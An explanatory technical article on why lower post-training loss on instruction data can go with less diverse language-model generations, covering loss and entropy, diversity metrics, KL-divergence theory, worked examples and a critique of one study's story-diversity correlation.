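# Why lower post-training loss can mean less diverse generations

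## What loss and output diversity measure

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Developers train it by lowering its loss, a number that is higher when the model predicts real text less accurately. A lower loss generally means a better model. Most models are then trained further on example answers, so that they respond to requests instead of just continuing a text. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that models with a lower loss on the example answers gave less varied outputs. This is surprising because a request for a story has many good answers, and a model that predicts good answers better might seem likely to produce a wider variety of them.

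### Training stages and loss

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, developers train a model on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, so that at each position it gives more probability to the token that comes next. The result is a base model. Given a question, a base model may answer it or add more questions, since both continuations occur on the web.

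Post-training is all the training after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with example responses and train the model to predict those responses token by token. Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and shifts probability towards the one that a person or another model preferred. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own responses, and training raises the probability of those that earn a high reward, for instance by passing a test. Of these stages, only SFT normally trains the model to minimise the loss on example responses.

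To compute that loss, take the probability the model gives to each token of an example response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the response's log-likelihood. Cross-entropy loss is the same sum with its sign reversed, averaged over tokens:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | prompt, earlier tokens)

where T is the number of tokens. Suppose a response has two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. With logarithms to base 2, the log-likelihood is −1 − 3 = −4 bits and the loss is 2 bits per token. (Most papers use natural logarithms and give the loss in nats; 2 bits is about 1.39 nats.) Perplexity is 2 raised to the loss in bits, here 4, which means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If fine-tuning lifts the second probability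 to 1/2, the log-likelihood rises to −2, the loss falls to 1 and the perplexity falls to 2. On a fixed set of examples, the three numbers carry the same information.

Training loss is averaged over the examples the model trains on, so it can fall simply because the model memorises them. Validation loss is averaged over examples held back from the same collection, so it normally falls only when what the model has learned carries over to new cases. If outputs become more uniform while validation loss rises, the model is probably overfitting, and the obvious remedy is to stop training earlier. If outputs become more uniform while validation loss is still falling, the model is losing variety even as it fits the collection better, which needs another explanation. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned on Tulu 3, a public mixture of about 940,000 instruction examples, chose learning rates by perplexity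 on a held-out portion, and compared diversity with validation log-likelihood.

Held-out examples share the patterns of the collection they come from, so a low validation loss indicates a good fit to that collection. The collection may contain only a fraction of the answers people would accept.

For a related reason, models cannot be ranked by losses measured on different datasets. Cross-entropy is the sum of the data's own entropy (how unpredictable the responses are even to a perfect predictor) and the loss added by the model's errors. A perfect model reaches zero loss when every prompt has exactly one possible response, but no model can average below 3 bits per response when every prompt has eight equally common ones. Per-token loss also depends on how software splits text into tokens. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) added special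 tokens for runs of spaces and could then represent code with about 30% fewer tokens, which reduces the number that the total loss is divided by.

Loss measures how well a model predicts a dataset, not how diverse the model's own outputs are. Some researchers have nevertheless used perplexity as a stand-in for diversity, and *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) explains why that fails. A dialogue model that puts all its probability on "I don't know" has infinite perplexity if the data contain any other reply, so perplexity does penalise extreme uniformity. But a model that spreads its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary also has very high perplexity, even though it is as diverse as a model can be.

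### Entropy, modes and temperature

Entropy is the basic measure of spread. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is −Σ p log p. If a model asked for a story writes fantasy, crime, romance and science fiction equally often, the entropy of the genre is 2 bits. If 97% of the stories are fantasy and each of the other genres makes up 1%, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits. Raising 2 to the entropy gives an effective number of genres, which drops from 4 to about 1.2 even though all four still appear.

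A mode here is a distinct kind of answer that holds a sizeable share of the probability, such as a genre, a type of plot, or a method of solving an equation. The even model has four genre modes and the lopsided model has one. Researchers call this kind of fall in diversity "mode collapse" or "diversity collapse". "Narrowing" is more neutral, since the change is often partial.

Entropy can be measured over the next token or over whole answers, and one can change without the other. For example, a model may spread probability across a dozen ways to begin a sentence even though they all lead to the same story. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn et al., 2024) measured both kinds of entropy and found that SFT and reward-based training affect them differently.

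To generate text, software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The temperature setting adjusts the probabilities before each draw, raising each one to the power 1/temperature and then rescaling them to sum to one. Two candidate tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 keep those probabilities at temperature 1. At 0.5 they become about 0.94 and 0.06, and at 2 about 0.67 and 0.33. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one, so repeated samples become identical.

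Loss is usually calculated at temperature 1, so changing the sampling temperature afterwards alters the diversity of the outputs but not the reported loss. Diversity scores from different studies are also hard to compare because sampling temperatures differ. Springer and colleagues sample at temperature 1 unless they say otherwise. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sample at 0.6 and cut off the least likely tokens, which lowers the variety of every model they test. The difference between two models sampled under the same settings can still be compared.

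### Measures of output diversity

Diversity is measured over a set of outputs, which can come from one prompt or from many. Narrowing is a fall in the diversity of outputs for a single prompt. To measure this per-prompt diversity, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, draw 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts, score each set of 16 and average the scores. They measure across-prompt diversity by taking the first output for each prompt and scoring those 500 together. A model that always gives the same correct capital city for each country has no per-prompt diversity but plenty across prompts. If it instead answered every question with a random pick from ten stock replies, it would have some per-prompt diversity but look very repetitive across prompts.

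The oldest scores count shared words. BLEU, a machine translation metric, measures how many short word sequences (n-grams) one text shares with another. Self-BLEU applies it to pairs of outputs from the same model, so a high Self-BLEU means low diversity. A related score, distinct-n, divides the number of different n-grams in a set of outputs by the total number. These scores take little compute and need no second model, but they measure only wording.

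In an example from Tevet and Berant, crowd workers answered the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" Two of the answers, "Not much" and "It was pretty dull", mean almost the same thing but have no words in common. Another answer, "Pretty much everything", shares a word with each of them and means the opposite. A word-overlap score therefore rates the two equivalent answers as less similar to each other than to the answer that contradicts them. Tevet and Berant also had people write sets of answers with deliberately high or low variety of content. N-gram scores separated these sets poorly, and human raters did much better than any automatic score then available. The same n-gram scores closely tracked changes in temperature. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes the form of a text and has less effect on its content, though their evidence was indirect and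 came from models of the GPT-2 generation.

Length also distorts diversity scores based on word counts. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, Shaib and colleagues (2024) scored a set of news articles in full, then only the first three sentences of each. On an n-gram diversity scale that runs up to 4, the full articles scored 2.64 and the openings 3.04, because longer texts repeat more words. Fine-tuning often changes the length of a model's answers, so a score that isn't corrected for length can change for that reason alone. Self-BLEU is less sensitive to length, and some later scores, including the one Karouzos and colleagues use, adjust for it.

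Embedding-based scores try to measure differences in meaning. A text embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The most common score is one minus the average cosine similarity across all pairs of outputs, which is zero when all the outputs have the same embedding. Karouzos and colleagues applied both n-gram and embedding scores to Olmo 3 Think, an openly released model with 7 billion parameters, and to its base model. On creative-writing prompts, the n-gram score rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 after post-training, which indicates more diversity, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, which indicates less.

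Average distance has a limitation too, because it doesn't measure how many outputs are distinct. Suppose a model writes 16 stories that fall into two groups of eight, identical within each group (distance 0) and unrelated between groups (distance 1). The average distance over all pairs is 0.53. A second model that writes 16 different stories, with every pair 0.53 apart, gets the same score, although the first model produced only two distinct stories.

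The Vendi score separates these cases. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted it from ecology, where the exponential of the entropy serves as an effective number of species. They put the similarities between n outputs into an n-by-n matrix, divide it by n, and take the exponential of the entropy of the resulting matrix's eigenvalues. The score is 1 if all the outputs are identical and n if none resembles another. It is exactly 2 for the two groups of identical stories and about 7.7 for the sixteen evenly spaced stories. The score cannot exceed the number of samples, so with sixteen outputs it is at most 16, even if the model can produce more kinds of answer. It also inherits any flaws in the embeddings used to measure similarity.

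Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based diversity scores. They split diversity into variety (how many categories are present), balance (how evenly the items fall among them) and disparity (how different the categories are), then built datasets in which only one of these changed at a time. Average pairwise distance did worse than several alternatives, including the Vendi score, and its performance roughly halved between simulated data and real sentences. It also ranked datasets differently depending on the embedding model. Su and colleagues advise against using it at all, which is a reason for some caution because much of the research on narrowing relies on it. Their advice applies only partly to fine-tuning studies, however, because their tests used sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, while fine-tuning studies tend to score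 a handful of longer outputs per prompt. None of the 21 scores responded to one component alone, so a lower Vendi score may mean that some kinds of answer have vanished or only that one kind has become dominant.

Another diversity score measures logical conflict between outputs. To compute it, Kirk and colleagues run a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, on pairs of outputs. More contradictions and fewer implications give a higher score. But the score doesn't distinguish contradictions that come from a real range of views from those that come from incoherence.

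Semantic entropy uses labels instead of distances. Springer and colleagues ask models for a story that begins "Once upon a time". A second language model gives each story a one-word label for each of eight attributes: a summary, the main character's name, location, genre, narrative structure, cultural context, style of worldbuilding and imagery. They compute the entropy of the labels for each attribute and average the eight results. This measure comes closest to counting modes, and it is easy to interpret. High location entropy, for example, means that the stories take place in many different places. But the measure only captures variation in the chosen attributes, so a model that varied only its endings would score close to zero. The score can also be too high. If the second model labels one story's location "forest" and another's "woods", the entropy goes up even though the setting is the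 same. Incoherent stories also receive labels, so part of a base model's high score may reflect variety that nobody would want.

For mathematics and programming there is a more practical measure, pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single sample is correct with probability p, then pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Because p is unknown, Chen and colleagues draw a larger number n of samples (200 in their work), count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random k of the n would include at least one:

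pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The average over problems depends on how a model's chances of success are distributed among them. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves the first and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with ten samples the first model reaches 99.9% while the second stays at 50%. The best temperature changes with k for the same reason. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at temperature 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8.

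Pass@k measures only whether at least one of k answers is right, so a hundred copies of one correct proof score the same as a hundred different correct proofs. It also rises when a model becomes more accurate, so the telling sign of lost diversity is pass@1 rising while pass@k at large k falls. Some researchers therefore count differences between answers directly. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of distinct final answers among 100 attempts at a problem and, separately, the share of distinct sequences of arithmetic steps. When a problem has only one right answer, a fall in the number of distinct final answers may just mean fewer mistakes, but the share of distinct step sequences can show that a model has settled on a single method.

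## Theory: how fitting data can narrow or widen a model's outputs

Lowering the loss on a dataset moves a model's probabilities towards the proportions in the data. This can make the model's outputs more or less varied, depending on how the data compare with what the model produced before.

### The lowest possible loss

Take one prompt, and let p be the share of each response in the data and q the probability the model gives it. The average loss per response is −Σ p log q. Adding and subtracting Σ p log p splits this into two parts:

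−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

The first part is the data's entropy. The second, the loss added by the model's errors, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p are identical. A model that reaches the minimum loss therefore matches the data's distribution exactly, so its outputs are as varied as the data.

A model whose loss is close to the minimum must also be close to the data in diversity. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure diversity by the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt coincide. They prove that the collision probabilities of the model and the data differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence in nats. The same bound applies if exact matches are replaced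 by partial similarity between responses, scored from 0 to 1. The bound rules out any narrowing that persists as the model approaches a perfect fit, but it is weak for long texts. A KL divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over 200 tokens, which gives a bound of about 1.41, and two probabilities can't differ by more than 1 anyway.

### Three routes in a worked example

Suppose stories differ only in their setting, and a base model chooses each of eight settings with probability 1/8: a forest, a castle, a village, the sea, a desert, a city, a mountain and a spaceship. In the fine-tuning data, 70% of stories take place in a forest and 10% each in a castle, in a village and at sea. The base model's loss on this data and its output entropy are both 3.00 bits. The entropy of the data is 1.36 bits, so the other 1.64 bits of the loss are KL divergence.

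Averaging the base model's probabilities with those of the data imitates a half-finished fine-tuning run. The forest then has a probability of about 0.41, the other three settings in the data have 0.11 each, and the four absent from the data have 0.06 each. The loss is 1.84 bits and the entropy is 2.59 bits. A perfect fit brings both to 1.36 bits. The effective number of settings falls from 8 in the base model to 6 at the halfway point and about 2.6 at a perfect fit, while the loss on new stories from the same source falls throughout. This route is *fitting narrow data*, and it involves no overfitting.

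In the reverse case, a model starts with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 for the same four settings, and the data are spread evenly over them. Its loss starts at 2.62 bits because three quarters of the stories have settings to which it gives a probability of only 0.1 each. A perfect fit lowers the loss to 2.00 bits and raises the entropy from 1.36 to 2.00 bits. *Fitting broad data* therefore lowers the loss and makes the outputs more varied.

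Training on the narrow data could continue past the perfect fit until the model gives the forest 0.97 and the castle, the village and the sea 0.01 each. The model could reach this point by *memorising single answers*, in this case one particular forest story for the prompt. The training loss due to the setting is then only 0.04 bits on that story. On new stories the loss rises from 1.36 to 2.02 bits, while the entropy drops to 0.24 bits.

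| Route | Model | Loss on new stories (bits) | Output entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting narrow data | Base model, eight equal settings | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| | Equal mixture of base model and data | 1.84 | 2.59 |
| | Perfect fit | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| Fitting broad data | Before fine-tuning | 2.62 | 1.36 |
| | Perfect fit | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Memorising single answers | After overfitting the narrow data | 2.02 | 0.24 |

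A researcher who compares only the base and final models can confuse memorisation with fitting narrow data, because the overfitted model still has lower validation loss (2.02 against 3.00 bits) and lower entropy than the base model. To tell the two apart, the researcher needs either checkpoints from the middle of training, when validation loss was even lower, or an estimate of the data's own entropy.

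Widening also happens with real data. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on human solutions to programming problems and compared the structure of the programs. Before fine-tuning, the models' median collision probabilities ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 times the human level, so some models were more varied than humans and others less. Fine-tuning moved both the high and low ratios towards 1. On three social surveys, three of the four models began with ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, and with enough data all four came close to 1. Both kinds of data favour widening because many people answered each survey question and solved each programming problem.

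### When loss equals output entropy

In three rows of the table, the loss and the output entropy are the same number. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, proposed this equality as a test of a language model, and later work calls it entropy calibration:

−Σ p log q = −Σ q log q

The condition requires a model's average loss on real text to equal its average loss on its own output, which is its output entropy. If a model meets this condition both before and after fine-tuning, its output entropy falls by the same amount as its loss on the data. This is the most direct theoretical link between lower loss and lower diversity, but it holds only when the condition is met at both points.

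A model that fits the data perfectly is always calibrated, meaning that its entropy equals its loss. A calibrated model can still fit badly, as the base model in the example does on the narrow data, where its entropy and loss are both 3.00. When entropy is above the loss, the model spreads its probability too widely for the data, as the half-trained mixture does. When entropy is below the loss, the model concentrates its probability too much, as it does after memorisation and before fitting the broad data.

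Braverman and colleagues also showed how to make the loss and entropy equal again. Their method raises all the model's probabilities to a common power, rescales them to sum to one, and uses the power that gives the lowest loss on the data. At that power the loss and entropy are equal, and the loss is lower than before unless they were equal already. In the story example, squaring the mixture's probabilities, which is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5, reduces its loss from 1.84 to 1.52 bits and its entropy from 2.59 to 1.41 bits. A slightly smaller power would make them equal. For a real language model, the power must apply to the probabilities of whole texts instead of single tokens. Rescaling would then require a sum over every possible text, so the exact method is impractical.

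In practice, base models' generations often have higher entropy than the models' loss on human text, so a low loss doesn't ensure equally low entropy. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human-written web text, but the equivalent figure for its own generations was 61.2. Small errors accumulate as a model writes, because each unusual token becomes part of the context for the next one. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) found the same accumulation of errors in base models with up to about 70 billion parameters. Larger models did little better on ordinary text, though they improved somewhat on code.

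Cao and colleagues then compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning lowered output entropy but raised the loss, whereas Springer and colleagues found that a lower loss goes with less variety. The results differ because the two groups measured loss on different data. Cao and colleagues used Wikipedia passages, human-written stories and programming solutions, while Springer and colleagues used held-out instruction examples. In the story example, a model that fits the narrow data perfectly has the lowest possible loss on those data, but its loss on stories spread over all eight settings is infinite because it gives four of them no probability. Following earlier work, Cao and colleagues use loss on human text as their measure of diversity, with a higher loss indicating less diversity.

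### Meaning and wording

A story involves a choice of what to tell and a choice of how to phrase it. Springer and colleagues build their explanation of narrowing on this distinction. They write the probability of a response y to a prompt x as

P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) Q(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over possible meanings z. (They write it as an integral.) R(z | x) is the probability of each meaning given the prompt, such as a story about a departure set in a village. Q(y | x, z) is the probability of each wording once the meaning is fixed. Developers mainly want post-training to change Q, so that a model responds better whatever meaning it expresses. But SFT fits the whole distribution, so it also replaces the base model's broad R with the narrower one in the fine-tuning data. Annotation-anchored training, a method that Springer and colleagues propose, aims to change Q and leave R alone.

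If every response has exactly one meaning label, the chain rule of entropy divides the total in the same way:

H(response) = H(meaning) + H(wording, given the meaning)

The loss on a response likewise divides into −log R(z | x) for the meaning and −log Q(y | x, z) for the wording. The two parts can differ greatly in size. If a 200-token story has a loss of 2 bits per token, its total loss is 400 bits. If the setting is the only part of the meaning that varies, and the model chooses evenly among eight settings, the setting accounts for 3 of those bits and the wording for the other 397.

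Suppose that fine-tuning teaches the model the style of the data and cuts the wording part of the loss to 297 bits. The loss drops from 2.00 to 1.50 bits per token, and the model still uses all eight settings equally often. Suppose instead that the wording part stays the same and the model's distribution of settings narrows to match the data. The loss for the whole story drops by 1.64 bits, which is a change from 2.000 to 1.992 bits per token. Few people would notice this on a loss curve, even though the effective number of settings has fallen by two thirds.

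Any correlation between loss and semantic diversity must therefore depend on how models learn, not just on how loss is defined. For example, it is plausible that models that fit the wording of the data more closely also fit its choice of meanings more closely, but only experiments can show how strong this connection is.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think that training can pick up a difference as small as 0.008 bits per token. Suppose a model gives answers with the same meaning 70% of the time on a group of questions, but this meaning is right for only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of every answer with that meaning would lower the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model has no such mismatches exactly when no adjustment of this kind can reduce its loss. They assume that pretraining finds the adjustments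 that are easy to learn. An adjustment is easy if the model can predict the meaning of its answer before generating the first word, because the adjustment must shift probability from that word onwards.

Their experiments on question answering support the idea. When base models answered in a word or a sentence, their confidence, measured over meanings instead of exact strings, was close to their accuracy. When the models reasoned step by step, which makes the final answer harder to predict at the start, their confidence did not reliably match their accuracy. Training on tokens can evidently set the proportions of meanings too. However, these were factual questions with a single right answer, so applying the result to story settings is an extrapolation.

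### Is maximum likelihood "mass-covering"?

According to a well-known argument, SFT should be good at preserving variety. KL divergence is asymmetric, and SFT minimises the forward direction, from the data to the model. Each response contributes p log(p/q), where p is its probability in the data and q is its probability under the model. If a response appears in the data, its contribution grows without limit as q approaches zero, so dropping it greatly increases the loss. For this reason Jha, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training*, describe SFT as "a mode-covering forward-KL objective"; other writers say "mass-covering". *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) calls forward KL "the ideal solution" for diversity in reinforcement learning, though intractable there. If the objective is mode-covering, it is odd that SFT loses modes.

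The penalty protects only the modes that are in the data. A spaceship story has p = 0 in the narrow data, so it contributes zero to the divergence whatever probability the model gives it. But any probability the model assigns to spaceship stories is unavailable for forest stories, and moving it there lowers the loss.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, worked this out formally. Their model is a mixture of old behaviour, with weight β, and new behaviour, with weight 1 − β, and the training data contain only new behaviour. When old and new outputs do not overlap, the divergence is

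log(1/(1 − β)) + KL(new data ‖ the model's new part)

The first term grows with β regardless of the other terms, so the best value of β is zero even if the model already represents the old behaviour perfectly. In the story settings example, the formula accounts for all 1.64 bits of the base model's KL divergence. The model puts half its probability on the four absent settings, which contributes log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The other 0.64 bits arise because it divides the remaining half evenly among the forest, the castle, the village and the sea.

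In this model, the remedy is to include old behaviour in the training data. If a fraction λ of the examples show it, the best weight for the old part becomes λ instead of zero. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also find that reinforcement learning keeps the old behaviour, but their comparison with SFT is uneven because the reinforcement learning target already includes old behaviour, while the SFT data leave it out.

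The shape of the model also matters. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues simulated both directions of KL divergence with bell curves, training on a new peak and measuring the overlap lost with an old one. When the model was a single bell curve, forward KL stretched it across both peaks and lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old peak, against 0.70 for reverse KL, which fits the usual intuition. When the model had a separate curve for each peak, forward KL moved probability out of the old one and lost 0.12 of the overlap, while reverse KL left the old peak largely intact. The researchers consider the model with two curves more realistic, since a base model already has many modes. Both simulations are much simpler than a neural network, in which the same parameters serve every prompt and training usually stops long before any setting reaches zero. They show which way training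 pushes the probability of absent modes, but not how far that probability will move in a real model.

Mass-covering makes a model's outputs more varied than a literal copy of the training set when the model cannot fit each example separately. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the need to cover every training text forces a model to "fill in the gaps" by giving probability to texts it has never seen. But the texts that fill the gaps between forest stories are mostly other forest stories, so the effect may do little to make stories about spaceships more likely.

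Modes can also go missing by chance. If 10% of suitable stories take place in a castle, a sample of ten stories will contain no castle about 35% of the time. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) shows that maximum likelihood training limits the harm from missing a rare response. With n training examples, the model will very probably either give the response at least half its true probability or lose no more than roughly 1/n of the total probability by missing it. In the second case, the loss can be infinite even though the model covers nearly everything else, so a high validation loss doesn't always mean that a model has lost many modes.

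### One response per prompt

Xu, Pillai and colleagues (2026) note in *TS2* that minimising cross-entropy recovers the distribution behind the data, and also that it drives a model towards a single token. Both statements are correct, and which effect occurs depends on how many responses the data contains for each prompt.

*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how a single training step changes the scores that a model converts into token probabilities. For each example, the cross-entropy gradient raises the score of the observed token in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other score in proportion to that token's own probability. If four tokens have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the third is the one in the data, their scores change in proportion to −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. The step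 lowers the scores of good alternatives as well as bad ones, so training on "I like coffee" also lowers the score of "tea".

When the data contain many responses to the same prompt, these pushes partly cancel. The average push on a token equals its share in the data minus its current probability, so it reaches zero when the two are equal. Training on a forest story lowers the score for castles, but training on castle stories raises it, and the model settles at 0.7 and 0.1. When the prompt has only one response, the observed token's share is 1 and no other response lowers its score, so the score can keep rising as long as training continues.

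Many instruction datasets contain one response per prompt, but many prompts resemble one another, so the model doesn't memorise the responses immediately. From a thousand different story requests, each with one story, it can learn how often each setting appears across the stories, and validation loss falls as it learns this. Repeated passes over the same examples make it easier for the model to link each prompt to its own story, and it then begins to overfit.

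Collision probabilities quantify the effect of sample size. If a model copied the frequencies in n responses drawn from the data, its expected collision probability would be C + (1 − C)/n, where C is the collision probability of the data. For the narrow story data, C is 0.52. The expected value is about 0.525 with 100 responses and about 0.57 with ten, but it is 1 with one response, because the model would always repeat that response. Averaged over many possible samples, the model's probabilities would still match those of the data exactly.

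This is the variance term in a more general formula by Skobelev and colleagues, which averages over fits to different samples. Variance between fits always raises the expected collision probability. The average error of the fits can offset this increase, and does so when a model starts out more spread-out than the data and has not yet learned the data's main modes. Small samples can therefore make a model's outputs either too similar or too varied. Skobelev and colleagues found both outcomes when they trained small transformers on artificial languages with known probabilities.

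In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) distinguish two ways fine-tuning can reduce diversity. A model may neglect rare patterns in the fine-tuning data, or it may forget what it learned in pretraining. In the story example, the drop in castles from 0.10 to 0.01 is neglect, and the drop in spaceships from 0.125 to zero is forgetting. More responses per prompt would help with the castles, but the spaceships would require either a different objective or data that include them.

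*Memory Dial* (2026) provides direct evidence that memorisation reduces variety, using a training setting that controls the pressure to memorise. As this setting rose from 0 to 1, the average word overlap between ten continuations of the same prompt increased steadily from 0.372 to 0.528. The test had only eight prompts, and some of the variety was of little value. For example, with no added pressure, one continuation placed the capital of France in "the city of Duesseur". *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports lower diversity in over-memorised models than in normally fine-tuned ones, on both an n-gram score and an embedding score. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), entropy under standard SFT fell markedly after each full pass through the data, as one would expect if repeated examples cause the memorisation.

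Entropy can rise during fine-tuning even if it ends at or below its starting value. Suppose a model sets 90% of its stories in a city and 10% in a forest, while the data has 10% in a city and 90% in a forest. At the start, the loss is 3.00 bits and the entropy is 0.47 bits. When the model reaches an even split, the loss has fallen to 1.00 and the entropy has risen to 1.00. When the model fits the data perfectly, both are 0.47. A researcher who measured entropy only at the beginning and end would find no change, although the share of stories set in a forest had risen from 10% to 90%.

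## Measured across training runs: higher likelihood, lower diversity

How closely loss and variety of meaning move together in real models is an empirical question. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned models under different settings and plotted each one's log-likelihood on held-out instruction examples against the semantic entropy of the stories it wrote. The models that predicted the held-out examples better wrote less varied stories. Researchers who used perplexity as a stand-in for diversity had assumed the reverse, and according to Tevet and Berant, it was often their only measure.

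### The story test

The test uses a single prompt, a request for a story that begins "Once upon a time". Fine-tuned models receive it as an instruction, while base models continue from the opening words. Each story can be up to 512 tokens long, and the models sample at temperature 1 without cutting off unlikely tokens.

Another language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, assigns the eight one-word labels to each story. The score is a plain average over the eight attributes, so names count as much as genres. Springer and colleagues report only this average, so a fall of 1.4 could mean that every attribute became less varied by 1.4, or that names and locations fell by 5.6 each while the other six attributes stayed the same.

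They also don't report how many stories each model wrote. Entropy estimated from only a few stories tends to be too low when there are many possible labels, a bias that Skobelev and colleagues also mention. The underestimate is normally larger for more varied models, so a small sample would shrink the measured difference between varied and uniform models. This bias is therefore unlikely to explain the correlation.

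The choice of judge affects the scores too. When GPT-5.4 labelled stories from the largest fine-tuned model, the entropy was 7.39, compared with 6.88 with the original judge. With either judge, this model scored as less varied than one trained with the alternative method that Springer and colleagues propose. But the researchers didn't use the second judge on base models or smaller models, so they didn't test whether the correlation itself holds with a different judge.

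### The models and their scores

Springer and colleagues pretrained three models, with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters, on web pages, Reddit posts, news, books, Wikipedia and mathematical text. They trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research recommends for making the best use of a fixed computing budget. Almost a tenth of the text came from FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions. The base models had therefore already been trained on some text like that used in fine-tuning, which may reduce the measured effect of fine-tuning.

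They then fine-tuned each model on the 939,344 examples of Tulu 3 for one epoch (a single pass through the data). With 512 examples per update, a full run takes about 1,800 updates. The table gives the average entropy of the stories before and after fine-tuning.

| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Base model | After SFT | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 12 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 1.38 |
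| 1 billion | 20 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 1.83 |
| 2.5 billion | 50 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 1.68 |

If the scores are in bits, as they are for Springer and colleagues' other story dataset, the effective number of labels for a typical attribute fell from about 300 to 116 in the smallest model and from about 377 to 118 in the largest.

Springer and colleagues write that the loss of diversity gets worse with scale, but it doesn't worsen steadily across these three models. The 1-billion-parameter model loses the most diversity, and after fine-tuning the largest model is as varied as the smallest. The scores have no error bars, so it is hard to know whether a difference of 0.2 would appear again in a second training run. The evidence that the loss grows with model size comes mainly from the much larger Qwen and Llama models that other developers have released, and from *NoveltyBench* (2025), a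 diversity benchmark on which larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones.

### What the correlation covers

The plot of likelihood against diversity almost certainly shows Springer and colleagues' own small models, though this isn't entirely clear. The part of the paper that presents the plot introduces only the released Qwen and Llama models, whose fine-tuning settings Springer and colleagues did not choose. But the plot compares different fine-tuning settings and includes models trained with annotation-anchored training, which is their own method.

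Springer and colleagues state that the relationship holds across model sizes, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update) and training durations. They give no correlation coefficient, slope or number of runs, either overall or for each model size, so the direction of the relationship is clear but its strength is not. They also don't explain how they varied the duration when the settings they list specify a single epoch.

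The diversity score comes entirely from one story prompt, while the log-likelihood of held-out Tulu 3 examples depends largely on text that has nothing to do with stories. Tulu 3 covers mathematics, programming, factual questions and safety as well as creative writing, including about 64,000 examples from one mathematics dataset and 100,000 from two safety datasets. Measuring loss only on held-out stories would better test whether models become less varied because they fit the stories in the data.

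Springer and colleagues also measured diversity on three sets of dialogue prompts, where SFT models again gave less varied answers than models trained with their method. But they scored those answers by embedding distance, and the plot of diversity against likelihood uses semantic entropy, so it appears to cover only the stories. The models are also weak by current standards. After SFT, the largest solved 35.4% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. The correlation was found in these models on one prompt. It may well hold for larger models and other open-ended requests, but this plot isn't enough to show that.

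### Why the two might move together

Springer and colleagues attribute the correlation to fitting narrow data. Larger models fit the data more tightly, which would explain why they lose more variety. In the paper, they call the correlation "consistent with" this idea. In their plain-language summary for ICML, a machine learning conference, they make the stronger claim that they "show the problem comes from what fine-tuning rewards". The correlation alone doesn't justify that claim, because several other things change along with likelihood.

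Model size is one of them, but it is probably not the main cause of the correlation. The 2.5-billion-parameter model almost certainly predicts Tulu 3 better than the 0.6-billion one, which is a quarter of its size and saw a quarter of the pretraining text. Yet after SFT, the two models' stories are equally varied. If better fit lowered diversity in the same way across sizes, the larger model's stories would be less varied. So much of the correlation must come from differences between runs of the same model.

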